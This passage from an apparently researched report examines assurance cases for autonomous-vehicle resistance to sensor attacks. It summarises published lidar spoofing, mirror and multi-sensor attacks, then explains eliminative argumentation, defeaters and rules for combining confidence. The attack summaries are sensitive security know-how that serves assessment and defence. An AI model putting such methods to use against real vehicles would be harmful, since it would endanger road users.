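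LoGoNet is the most relevant to the example because it was the only one of the nine detectors that used a camera. The attacks changed only the lidar data, yet LoGoNet missed the target vehicle in at least 68% of the attacked cases. An unaffected camera therefore does not guarantee that the fused output will contain the vehicle.

These rates overstate how often a real attack would hide a car from the driving system. Zhang, Panse and colleagues simulated the attacks and have not yet checked the results with physical equipment. They modelled the possibility that the attacking device fails to fire, but the success rates include only frames in which it did fire. They also count a car as missed unless the detector reports a box that overlaps the true one by at least 70%, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume. A vehicle might still brake for a car whose position it has estimated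 less accurately. Results from one research model that fuses camera and lidar are weak evidence about a production system with radar.

The comparison between detectors is less sensitive to these problems. Detectors that performed better on unaltered data tended to miss fewer real vehicles under attack, but they reported more false ones. Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute the increase in false reports largely to a common training method, in which developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to provide more examples. Detectors may learn from this to accept inserted objects as normal. Accuracy on unaltered data is therefore no substitute for attack tests, and passing one kind of attack test is weak evidence that a detector would pass another.

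### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The best-known base rate for adaptive attacks comes from image recognition. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences against manipulated inputs. The developers had generally tried to test these defences against adaptive attackers, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen by designing a new attack for each.

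All thirteen defences failed, but this does not show that every defence would. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample, which they were not, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of defences that survive would be about 21%, because 0.79^13 is roughly 0.05. The attackers could also change digital images directly, which is easier than deceiving a moving vehicle's sensors from the roadside.

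The figure also measures something different from the 0.20 in the example. All thirteen defences had looked good in their developers' own evaluations, so the study concerns how often a defence is weak given a favourable result. Estimating the 0.20 would also require counting the weak defences that failed their developers' tests and were never published. The thirteen failures are a good reason to suspect that 0.20 is too low, but they aren't enough to calculate a better estimate.

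The closest recent counterpart in perception is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which re-evaluated 11 defences against printed patterns that deceive camera-based detectors. The tests used 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses", although some types of defence were relatively robust, including those with complex or partly random models. This result is more moderate than thirteen out of thirteen, and suggests an assessor should examine the particular defence before assuming it will fail.

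The study also found that how accurately the system still detected the attacked object was a much better guide to a defence's performance than the defence's success at spotting the pattern, which was a poor guide. This is another reason for the test oracle to judge the vehicle's response, whether or not the software notices the pattern.

*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) makes a similar argument about lidar filters that delete isolated or implausible points. These filters reduce the effect of simple attacks, but an attacker can arrange false points to resemble a real object or keep them consistent over time. The argument is plausible, but the assessor cannot turn it into a number without a measured failure rate.

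### Interference that looks normal

Fleet monitoring depends on attacks having visible effects. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, studied an attack in which the sensor works as designed. They placed ordinary mirrors near a road, at a total cost of about 60 US dollars. A mirror can deflect the vehicle's laser pulses away from a real object, so that the object vanishes from the lidar data, or make another object appear in the wrong place. Because the lidar receives reflections of its own light, a check for foreign signals would not detect the attack.

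In tests with a vehicle running the Autoware driving system, the false objects caused unnecessary emergency braking. A monitoring team might notice this, at least if it investigates every hard stop. Hiding an obstacle is more dangerous because the vehicle continues as if the road were clear. A camera could still see the obstacle, and Yahia and colleagues discuss sensor fusion as a possible defence. That defence would depend on whether the fusion software relies on the camera, which is the question ATLAS raised about LoGoNet.

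A monitor that looks for low confidence would also miss some attacks. In most of the ATLAS tests that added false vehicles, the detectors gave at least a fifth of the false detections a confidence score above 0.7. This score is the detector's own rating of a detection, unrelated to the assessor's confidence in the claim.

Another gap is attacks that gradually degrade perception, which Khan and colleagues found no studies of. If an attacker could cause such a decline, a monitor that compares each day with the previous week might accept it as normal. That is a reason to test the monitor against slow changes, though no evidence yet shows that a roadside attacker could produce them.

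### Evidence against the worry

The research above shows that the four assumptions can fail. How often they fail on real vehicles is much less certain, and several findings suggest that published attack success rates are higher than real vehicles would see.

Fusion defeats many attacks. If an attacker removes a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite benchmark results showing that fusion makes systems more robust to attacks on one sensor. Newer lidars also make false returns harder to inject. Guesmi and Shafique describe some that vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the receiver can recognise its own. Attackers have found ways around some of these protections, but a developer who uses them has a better case for resistance to attack than the older experiments imply.

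Weather, lighting and uncertain aim also make an attack's effect on a sensor less precise, and an attacker may lack the detailed knowledge of the system that many experiments assume. An attack must also last. Hiding a car in a single frame achieves little because driving software tracks objects over time and tolerates an occasional missed detection. In ATLAS, for example, the success rate against PTT fell from about 85% to about 10% in one removal setting when the lidar data became clean again, although most of the detector's stored history still came from the attack.

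Researchers often test a chain of separate models instead of a complete driving system, which can also exaggerate an attack's effect. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a parked car appear likely to move. Apollo does not predict the motion of nearly stationary objects, so the attack would fail at that step.

Finally, a successful attack on perception does not always cause a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted the effects of an attack directly into a simulated vehicle's list of detected objects, without carrying out the attack itself. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none under normal conditions. False obstacles caused emergency braking in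 41.8% of highway runs, but no collisions with the obstacles themselves.

The 27.3% should not reassure the developer in the example much, because an attack that works in a quarter of attempts still refutes the top claim. The simulated vehicle also used only lidar and had no defences against attack, so the figure measures the consequences of a successful deception, not how likely one is.

The practical difficulties of an attack offer less protection at higher speeds. Attacks on lidar become harder at close range, where an object returns many more points, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a reported attack that removed an object at 5 metres but worked less well at shorter distances. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 6 metres to stop, so the attacker would have to hide a stopped car until the vehicle was almost that close. At 100 km/h the braking distance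 is about 64 metres, excluding reaction time, so the attacker could let the car reappear at 50 metres and the vehicle would still hit it. A developer who relies on the difficulty of close-range attacks should therefore limit that argument to low speeds, or show that the attacks also fail at the distances where a fast vehicle has to start braking.

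## Listing and removing doubts by eliminative argumentation

An assumption that all four items of evidence share is a reason to doubt the top claim, even if every item supports it. Eliminative argumentation builds the assurance case around such reasons. The assessor lists whatever might make the claim false and becomes more confident as evidence removes entries from the list. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their *Eliminative Induction* (2013) argued that a successful test is meaningful only when someone states which doubt it removes.

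The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 objected to drawing general laws from lists of favourable instances. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) retells an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who made Bacon's method more precise. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, the zoologist Karl von Frisch tested whether they would return to a source of sugar on blue cardboard. If they did, they might have been following its smell or shape. Repeating the test a thousand times would not remove that doubt, but changing the smell and shape would. For the same reason, another 3,000 scenarios that disturb one sensor at a time would remove no doubt about attacks on several sensors at once.

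### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a stated reason for doubt. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds and illustrate them with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird".

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim, by giving a reason why it is false | Tweety is a penguin |
| Undermining | The evidence, by giving a reason why it is unreliable | Tweety is really a bat |
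| Undercutting | The inference, by describing a case where the evidence is sound but the claim may still be false | Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to fly |

To find defeaters, the assessor checks the argument for counter-examples to each claim, faults in each piece of evidence and exceptions to each inference. Removing one doubt often raises others. Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The doubts are that experts might find an ambiguity in the design, or that users might press the wrong key because the markings are ambiguous. The developer answers with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

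Both answers are open to question. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, or may cover too few trials, atypical users or atypical conditions. These six specific doubts replace the two general ones. The assessor could keep questioning the answers forever, but in practice stops when further questions no longer seem credible.

### Ten doubts about the stopped car

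Applying the method to the running example requires a few more invented details. The test engineers deceived one sensor in some of the 3,000 scenarios and switched one off in others. The penetration testers had the design documents and could vary published attacks freely, but their contract covered only attacks on one sensor at a time. They also repeated some of the suite's scenarios and watched the vehicle brake. The monitoring software raises an alarm when the sensors disagree, and did so during some of the penetration testers' attacks.

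| Kind | Doubt | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A published pattern or covering hides the stopped car | Test suite: the vehicle braked in time in every such scenario |
| Rebutting | A published laser attack hides the stopped car | Test suite: the same result |
| Rebutting | An unpublished attack on one sensor hides the stopped car | Redundancy analysis: the other two sensors suffice |
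| Rebutting | Someone who knows the fusion rule attacks all three sensors at once | Nothing |
| Undermining | The suite's pass rule accepted runs in which the vehicle braked too late | Penetration test: the testers watched the braking themselves |
| Undermining | The redundancy analysis describes an outdated design | Test suite: with one sensor off, the vehicle behaved as the analysis predicted |
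| Undermining | The monitoring software was not working | Penetration test: the testers' attacks set off the alarm |
| Undercutting | A small change to a tested attack would have worked | Penetration test: the testers varied the attacks and had no open finding at the end |
| Undercutting | The fusion software trusts one deceived sensor over two sound ones | Test suite: the car stayed in the combined output when one sensor was deceived |
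| Undercutting | Dirt or wear has put a sensor out of action on vehicles in service | Fleet monitoring: the sensors did not disagree for a year |

The evidence removes nine of the ten doubts. The remaining doubt is that someone who knows the fusion rule could attack all three sensors, a case that none of the four items of evidence covers. This doubt is serious because researchers have already defeated several sensors together.

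In the table, a year without an alarm in the fleet record removes only a doubt about dirt and wear, because nobody knows whether anyone attacked the fleet. With the likelihood ratio of 4.75 from the example, the same record raises confidence in the top claim as much as a clean penetration test.

Some of the removals depend on others. The redundancy analysis removes the doubt about unpublished attacks only because the test suite shows that the design is current and that the fusion software does not rely too heavily on a deceived sensor. The suite therefore supports five of the nine removals, four directly and one indirectly. If the engineers found a serious fault in the suite, those five doubts could return.

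Removing a doubt also takes judgment, because even if every test passes, the tests can miss a small region where the system fails. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, prefer to say that evidence "resolves" a doubt, meaning it makes the doubt small enough to accept. An assessor who cannot resolve a doubt may mark it as residual, which a later section discusses.

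If testers find an attack that works, the developer has counter-evidence. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the options: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the finding was mistaken, or accept less confidence. Restricting the claim is the easiest. If the developer limited the top claim to attacks on one sensor, the remaining doubt would disappear from the table, even though the vehicle would be no harder to attack.

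### Why nine out of ten is not 0.9

Goodenough and colleagues write the result as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number removed, and call it a Baconian probability. The keypad markings scored 4|6 because the doubts about untypical users and untypical conditions remained. Goodenough and colleagues counted only the most specific doubts in each branch of the argument. Counting every line of the table is simpler and gives the stopped-car example a score of 9|10.

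A score of 10|10 would mean that the evidence had removed every doubt on the list. Goodenough and colleagues insist that the notation is not a fraction, and the score has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. In the example, one reproducible attack refutes the top claim, so an assessor who sees a 50% chance that the attack on all three sensors works cannot have more than 0.5 confidence in the claim, even if the evidence removes the other nine doubts.

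Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA, objects that this use of Baconian probability lacks what made Cohen's original valid. Cohen imagined a fixed series of tests for each class of hypothesis. Each test varied a new factor along with all the earlier ones, and the factors were ordered by how likely they were to expose a false hypothesis. A hypothesis that had passed the fourth test was therefore better supported than one that had passed only the third. The increase in support from the third test to the fourth might still differ from the increase from the first to the second, and ranks from different series were not comparable.

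Such ranks are like places in a race. Second place is better than third, but you can't work out the runners' speeds by adding or dividing their places. Eliminative argumentation drops the fixed order and counts doubts instead, which treats them all as equally important. Graydon illustrates the problem with two doubts about a software test report. One is that the testers examined the wrong version of the software, and the other is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Each counts as one doubt, though the second is almost absurd.

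The count also depends on how finely the assessor divides the doubts. The doubt about dirt and wear could be split into three, one for each sensor. The doubt about all three sensors could also be split into three, because the attacker might use one object that deceives them all, a separate device for each, or an object combined with a laser.

| How the assessor writes the list | Doubts removed | Doubts remaining | If misread as a fraction |
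|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doubts, as above | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Dirt and wear split into three | 11 of 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Attack on all three sensors split into three | 9 of 12 | 3 | 0.75 |

The vehicle and the evidence are the same in every row. Graydon also reviews a proposal by Duan and others to use the numbers of removed and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a probability distribution. Under this proposal, an arbitrary choice of wording would affect the calculated probability.

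Goodenough and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem before Graydon wrote. They described a software example that scored 1|2 or 3|4 depending on whether the analyst counted paths through the program or blocks of code. They advised looking at the doubts that remain, since one remained either way. This works for the second row of the table but not for the third, where the number of remaining doubts rises from one to three although nobody has learned anything new.

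They also argued that weighting the doubts was not essential, because a developer would not pad a list with trivial doubts any more than with trivial hazards. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. Doubts might in practice be similar enough in importance for a count to be useful, but he knew of no study that had tested this. He recommends renaming the measure and telling readers that nobody has established its validity.

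An assessor can use the method without counting doubts. Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, rate confidence as low, moderate or high and write down the rule behind each rating, so another assessor can see the rule and may disagree with it. For a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that it has no defects, and a formal proof would raise this to high. For the stopped car, a sensible rule would keep confidence low while the attack on all three sensors is unresolved, however many other doubts the evidence removes.

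### Defeaters of defeaters in Assurance 2.0

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats defeaters as challenges to an argument that otherwise gives positive reasons for the claim. An assessor can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even to express a vague suspicion. Someone then investigates it in its own small argument. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the developer has to change the original argument, and perhaps the vehicle. If it refutes the defeater, the original argument stands, and the developer can keep the defeater and its refutation as commentary for later reviewers.

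One way to refute a defeater is to attach another defeater to it. Suppose the developer answers the doubt about all three sensors by claiming that nobody at the roadside could synchronise three devices well enough. An assessor could reply that a single object that deceives all three sensors needs no synchronisation. If that objection holds, the developer's answer fails and the original doubt is open again.

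Assurance 2.0 labels each claim true, false or unsupported instead of counting how many doubts the evidence has removed. An open defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument. The example scores 9|10 in eliminative argumentation, but its top claim is unsupported in Assurance 2.0. The Assurance 2.0 result is more informative for a claim that one successful attack can refute.

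"Unsupported" is weaker than "false" because an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true. If the redundancy analysis is wrong, the vehicle may still resist attack for some other reason. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which states the direct opposite of a claim. Here it would be "An attacker can make the vehicle miss the stopped car". Any one successful attack would make this statement true, so the developer would have to rule out every possible attack to establish the top claim. An assessor can use an exact defeater to carry out eliminative argumentation within Assurance 2.0.

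Under the rules, an open defeater counts as false if the developer accepts it as a residual risk and justifies doing so. The top claim can then change from unsupported to true without any new evidence about the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues require the justification to cover both how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do. The decision to accept the risk needs close scrutiny because the top claim then depends on how good that justification is.

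### What a Defeater Card records

A one-line entry in a table is too short for someone who has to review the doubt two years later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and arranged the form around six questions. The last column below shows a filled-in card for the doubt that remains in the example.

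| Part of the card | What it records | Attack on all three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, type, version, date and status | Version 1, open |
| What? | The affected claim or evidence, the doubt and its source | Top claim; source: published attacks on several sensors |
| Why? | Reasons, assumptions and severity | One success refutes the claim; assumes that the attacker can learn the fusion rule |
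| Who? | The people or tools involved and their expertise | An outside specialist in sensor attacks |
| When? | Trigger, frequency and stage of the system's life | In service, especially if the fusion rule becomes public |
| Where? | Component and operating conditions | Fusion software, on roads that an attacker can stand beside |
| How? | Monitoring, countermeasures, their limits and the remaining risk | No countermeasure; the alarm does not respond when the sensors agree |

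One of the sample cards from Gohar and colleagues concerns a drone that combines radar, optical sensors and position broadcasts from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument assumed that combining sensors provides redundancy, but according to the card, fusion can amplify shared errors when the sensors are badly calibrated. The same objection applies to the stopped-car table, where a year without disagreement removed the doubt about dirt and wear. If wear affected several sensors in the same way, they might keep agreeing while all of them got worse.

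The cards make it easier to question a doubt already found, and filling in a card may expose an unwritten assumption. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on the drone and on a molecular program, but have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many harmless doubts and leaves out the dangerous ones. Neat cards could make such a list more convincing.

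### Experience in companies

Asking people for doubts counters confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Diemert and colleagues cite the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. The investigation found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the fleet had flown for 30 years. A developer whose monitoring has raised no alarms for a year could easily make the same mistake.

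The most detailed account of a company using the method comes from BlackBerry QNX, which certifies its operating system for uses that include road vehicles. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. Each had two versions, a conventional diagram for the auditors and a Bayesian belief network for the company's safety engineers. For the 2018 certification, the company used eliminative argumentation instead and found more than twenty problems it had previously missed. For those it could not fix at once, it sent the certification body thirteen requests, each admitting a departure from the standard and setting out a plan to correct it.

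Hobbs attributes much of this to a change in the question. Engineers had always confirmed that programmers published the results of an automatic code check when they submitted code for review. When the company instead asked whether anyone could think of a time this had not happened, some programmers said that people didn't always publish new results after revising the code. They had worried about this for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report. Another doubt was harder to remove because the company could not show that the faults it injected into its operating system for testing represented the random errors that occur in use.

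This is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, and any fresh approach might have found some of them. But six earlier rounds had missed them, which is reasonable evidence that the inverted question helps. Bloomfield and colleagues cite other reports of successful use, including one on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at the physics laboratory CERN.

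Some of the programmers already knew about the code-check problem, and the new question gave them a reason to mention it. The question would not have revealed a problem that nobody in the company had thought of, and an attack on several sensors could be such a problem.

### Doubts that nobody wrote down

A list of doubts is only as complete as the imagination of the people who write it. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces one question with another: instead of asking whether the subclaims fully support the top claim, the assessor has to ask whether anyone has missed a doubt. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, build this limit into the form of the argument:

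if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The three dots stand for exceptions that nobody has identified. Goodenough and colleagues compare these exceptions to hazards. No analyst can be sure of listing every hazard, partly because people may come to use a system in ways its designers never imagined.

In the example, this weakness could produce a perfect score. Suppose the engineers whose threat analysis omitted attacks on several sensors also listed the doubts. They would list only the nine doubts that the evidence removes, and they would report 9|9. An outsider who added the missing attack would lower the score to 9|10 but improve the assessment.

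The list of ten doubts still omits attacks on exactly two sensors, though it includes attacks on one and on all three. The altered traffic cone of Cao and colleagues, which both camera and lidar missed, is an attack of this kind, and none of the four items of evidence rules out such an attack on the vehicle. An assessor could add a doubt for it, which would change the score to 9|11, or reword the doubt about all three sensors to cover two or more, which would leave the score at 9|10.

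A systematic search would have found this gap. Three sensors can be attacked in seven combinations: each sensor alone, each pair, and all three together. For each combination, the assessor can go through the known ways of disturbing those sensors and ask which of them an attacker could combine. The search then no longer depends on someone happening to think of a pair, though it still misses any form of interference the assessor has not listed.

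An assessor can take the forms of interference from lists of past attacks. Gohar and colleagues suggest drawing doubts from logs and failure histories, and for vehicles, published surveys of sensor attacks serve a similar purpose. The assessor should turn every published attack into a doubt, even if its inventors tried it on only one sensor. Few researchers have attacked fused sensors, so the literature covers what an attacker can do to each sensor better than it covers which combinations work.

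Checklists of typical doubts for each type of evidence also help. For automatic code analysis, Goodenough's typical doubts are that the tool cannot detect some errors, that someone used it incorrectly, that a reviewer dismissed a real error, or that the analysis did not cover all the code. Most of these apply to a test suite with little change. Because evidence of the same type tends to share weaknesses, a second suite from the same generator would probably leave the same doubts open as the first.

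Outside teams can add doubts that the developer's staff would not think of, and Gohar and colleagues recommend third-party assessment as a defence against defeater hacking. The teams should list their doubts before they see the developer's evidence, since otherwise they may concentrate on doubts that it answers. They also need different knowledge from one another. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked independently but still made some of the same mistakes, and three teams of camera specialists might all overlook radar.

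The number of new doubts each team adds is a rough guide to how complete the list is. If the third team finds several serious doubts that the first two missed, a fourth would probably find more. If the third team finds none, the list may be nearly complete, or the three teams may think alike. The assessor can check whether they think alike by asking someone from another field to look for more doubts.

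## Combining confidence in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 can give the assessor a figure for confidence in the top claim, which a list of doubts cannot, but only after the argument has passed two other checks. Assessors first challenge the argument with defeaters and resolve them. They then establish that the remaining argument, which now contains only positive reasons, is logically sound. The December 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby lists these checks in this order in one passage and in the reverse order in another, but the confidence figure comes last in both.

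In the stopped-car example, the doubt about an attack on all three sensors is still open, so an assessor who follows the method stops without calculating anything. The calculations below apply when nobody has written down this tenth doubt and the assessor has only the other nine, which the evidence removes.

### Soundness and indefeasibility

A logical check has two parts, validity and soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows whenever its premises are true. In Assurance 2.0, software can check validity by confirming that all parts of the diagram are connected, that there is a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

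Bloomfield and Rushby concede that fallible people cannot know whether the premises are true. They ask instead for indefeasible belief, a standard from the theory of knowledge that *Assurance 2.0* had already adopted in 2020. Belief in a claim is indefeasible when the assessors have examined and answered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. Developers and assessors can also use this standard to decide when to stop.

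The standard is demanding because each step must be deductive, meaning the subclaims and sideclaim together guarantee the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims and sideclaim only make the parent claim likely, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

Indefeasible belief still falls short of certainty. Nobody knows how many sensors will fail on a given journey, or whether a piece of evidence is conclusive. Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers to describe this remaining uncertainty, compare arguments, find their weak parts and decide where a less critical system can rely on cheaper evidence.

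### Two withdrawn rules

Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a parent claim, both for steps in which every subclaim must be true. The more cautious one adds up the doubts. If the subclaims guarantee the parent claim, the parent can be false only when at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual doubts:

doubt(parent) ≤ doubt 1 + doubt 2 + … + doubt n

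This holds no matter how the subclaims depend on one another. Written in terms of confidence, it is the Fréchet lower bound for an intersection. The other rule multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the subclaims are independent.

*Confidence Measures*, an earlier presentation from SRI, where Rushby works, gave the doubt in the top claim as the sum of the doubts over all the evidence. It recommended using this sum to keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument, but advised against basing the overall decision on it.

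In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules as general methods. Confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim always ends up with a very low figure that hardly reflects how the argument is built. The published cases that Diemert and Weber counted averaged 110 items of evidence. With 0.99 confidence in each of 110 items, the product would be 0.33 and the sum of doubts would leave zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend both rules as a supplement, because a sharp drop in confidence can show where to investigate.

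### How much the doubts overlap

The replacement method treats confidence as the share of doubt that the evidence has removed. The assessor imagines all the ways in which the claim could be false, each with some probability. One item of evidence rules out some of them and another item rules out others. Confidence in the parent claim is the share that at least one item has ruled out:

conf(parent) = conf(A) + conf(B) − conf(A and B)

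The last term is the overlap, the share that both items rule out, which would otherwise count twice. Bloomfield and Rushby derive several rules from different assumptions about this overlap. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which automatically examines the code without running it, gives 90%.

- **Independent.** Static analysis rules out 90% of the possibilities that testing rules out, and 90% of those that testing leaves open. The overlap is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and confidence is 0.995. Multiplying the doubts gives the same result more quickly: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. This is the product of doubts.
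- **Nested.** Testing has already ruled out everything that static analysis rules out. The overlap is 0.90, and confidence stays at 0.95, the maximum of the two.
- **Disjoint.** Each item deals with a separate part of the doubt, so the overlap is zero. The assessor rates each item only on its own part, weights that part by its share of the total and adds up the results.

When nobody knows the overlap, the confidence must lie between the larger of the two figures and their sum, capped at 1. These limits, the Fréchet bounds for a union, can be far apart. Two items at 49% each could together justify anything from 49% to 98%, while the product of doubts gives 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions to see how much the result changes.

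The example of the disjoint case has three subclaims, about one hazard (weight 60%, confidence 90%), another hazard (weight 30%, confidence 95%) and everything else (weight 10%, confidence 80%). The weighted sum of the confidences is 90.5%. This calculation relies on the law of total probability, which is correct when exactly one of the cases applies, as when a journey takes place either by day or by night.

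A claim that no attack works, however, is true only if all its parts are true. If there is an 80% chance that the subclaim about everything else is true, confidence that all three are true cannot exceed 80%, whatever the weights. The weighted sum can estimate how likely the vehicle is to withstand an attack picked at random in proportion to the weights, but an adaptive attacker would target the weakest part. The sum also overstates confidence that the vehicle withstands every attack.

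### When each step depends on the previous one

Some subclaims form a sequence. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It had three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within one day | 48% |
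| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 56% |

With the rules then available, the sum of doubts gave a confidence of zero and the product gave about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example with their new method. The right calculation is a conditional chain, because the subclaims do not deal with separate parts of the doubt and none can make up for the failure of another. The chain multiplies confidence in the first step by confidence in the second given the first, and so on. The later subclaims already describe what happens once the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chain also gives about 22%, and the old product was right for this argument.

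The product of doubts would have given 96%, which is absurd because the procedure fails if detection fails, and detection is more likely to fail than not. The assessor therefore has to understand what an argument step does before choosing a rule, because they cannot spot a bad choice from the numbers alone.

### The rules applied to the stopped car

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on an example in which the assessor has confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three subclaims. The last column below applies the same rules to the developer's four items of evidence, each of which raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.826 on its own.

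| Rule | Arrangement it suits | Three subclaims | Four items at 0.826 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Every subclaim must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Product of confidences | Every subclaim must hold, and they are independent | 0.612 | 0.47 |
| Conditional chain | Each subclaim builds on the previous ones | 0.761 | Needs conditional figures |
| Average | Separate parts of the doubt, equally important | 0.85 | 0.826 |
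| Weighted sum | Separate parts of the doubt, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 | 0.826 with any weights |
| Maximum | One item covers everything that the others cover | 0.90 | 0.826 |
| Product of doubts | Each item supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 0.997 | 0.999 |

For the conditional chain, Bloomfield and Rushby assume a confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 in the third given the other two.

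The sum of doubts and the product of confidences suit a claim that fails as soon as one of four conditions fails, for example one condition for each component. They do not fit these four items, because the top claim could be true even if the penetration test were worthless. The average and the weighted sum do not fit either, because the developer offers each item in support of the whole claim, not for a separate kind of attack.

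That leaves the maximum and the product of doubts. If all four items rule out the same attacks, three of them add nothing and confidence stays at 0.826. If they are independent, confidence rises to 0.999. The same evidence therefore leaves about 190 times as much doubt in the first case as in the second. A more detailed argument could also contain a chain, because the redundancy analysis is convincing only if the test suite has shown that the engineers analysed the current design.

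The product of doubts also wrongly credits each item with the full 0.826, although the assessor already had a confidence of 0.50 before seeing any evidence. An item that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false is worthless as evidence and leaves confidence at 0.50. Yet the product of doubts combines four such items into a confidence of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Bayes' rule counts the prior only once and leaves confidence at 0.50.

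Bloomfield and Rushby would probably have screened out such items, because they check how well evidence discriminates between a true and a false claim. The product of doubts still gives too much credit to weak evidence that passes this check. Four independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, should raise confidence from 0.50 to 0.94, but the product of doubts gives 0.99. For the likelihood ratio of 4.75 in the example, Bayes' rule gives 0.998 instead of 0.999, which leaves about twice as much doubt.

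### Confidence that the items are independent

Multiplying the doubts requires a sideclaim that the items are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of any rule by the confidence in its sideclaim. If the assessor has 0.8 confidence that the four items are independent, the combined confidence is 0.999 × 0.8 ≈ 0.80.

This is lower than the 0.826 that a single item justifies. Bloomfield and Rushby's own example has a similar result. Testing and static analysis together give 99.5% confidence, but multiplying by 90% confidence in their independence reduces this to 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. They interpret this as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But a favourable static analysis should not make anyone less confident that the program has no unreachable code.

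The fall comes from the multiplication, which gives the parent claim no credit at all if the sideclaim is false. That makes sense when the argument has nothing else to rest on. If the four items turn out to overlap completely, however, the assessor still has as much evidence as one item provides. A weighted average of the two cases takes this into account:

0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.826 = 0.96

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) consider a formula between these two. If the sideclaim is false, the argument supports neither the parent claim nor its negation, so they give the parent claim a probability of 0.5. For the stopped car, this gives 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

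| If the items are not independent, the assessor | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| gives the top claim no credit | 0.80 |
| treats the top claim as equally likely to be true or false | 0.90 |
| falls back on the strength of a single item | 0.96 |

The weighted average with 0.826 is the most reasonable of these for the example, if 0.826 is a fair figure for one item. It also assumes that the items are either fully independent or completely overlapping, but real evidence usually overlaps in part. An assessor who reports 0.80 should explain that it is a cautious product, because a reader may mistake it for the probability that the claim is true.

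Hafver and colleagues advise against using their own formula, because a probability suggests more precision than the underlying knowledge can support. A reader cannot tell from the number whether it came from good data or a guess. They prefer to label claims true, false or uncertain, and a parent claim is uncertain whenever its sideclaim is not known to be true. The independence of the four items is in question, so an argument that relies on it would leave the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested this method on real cases.

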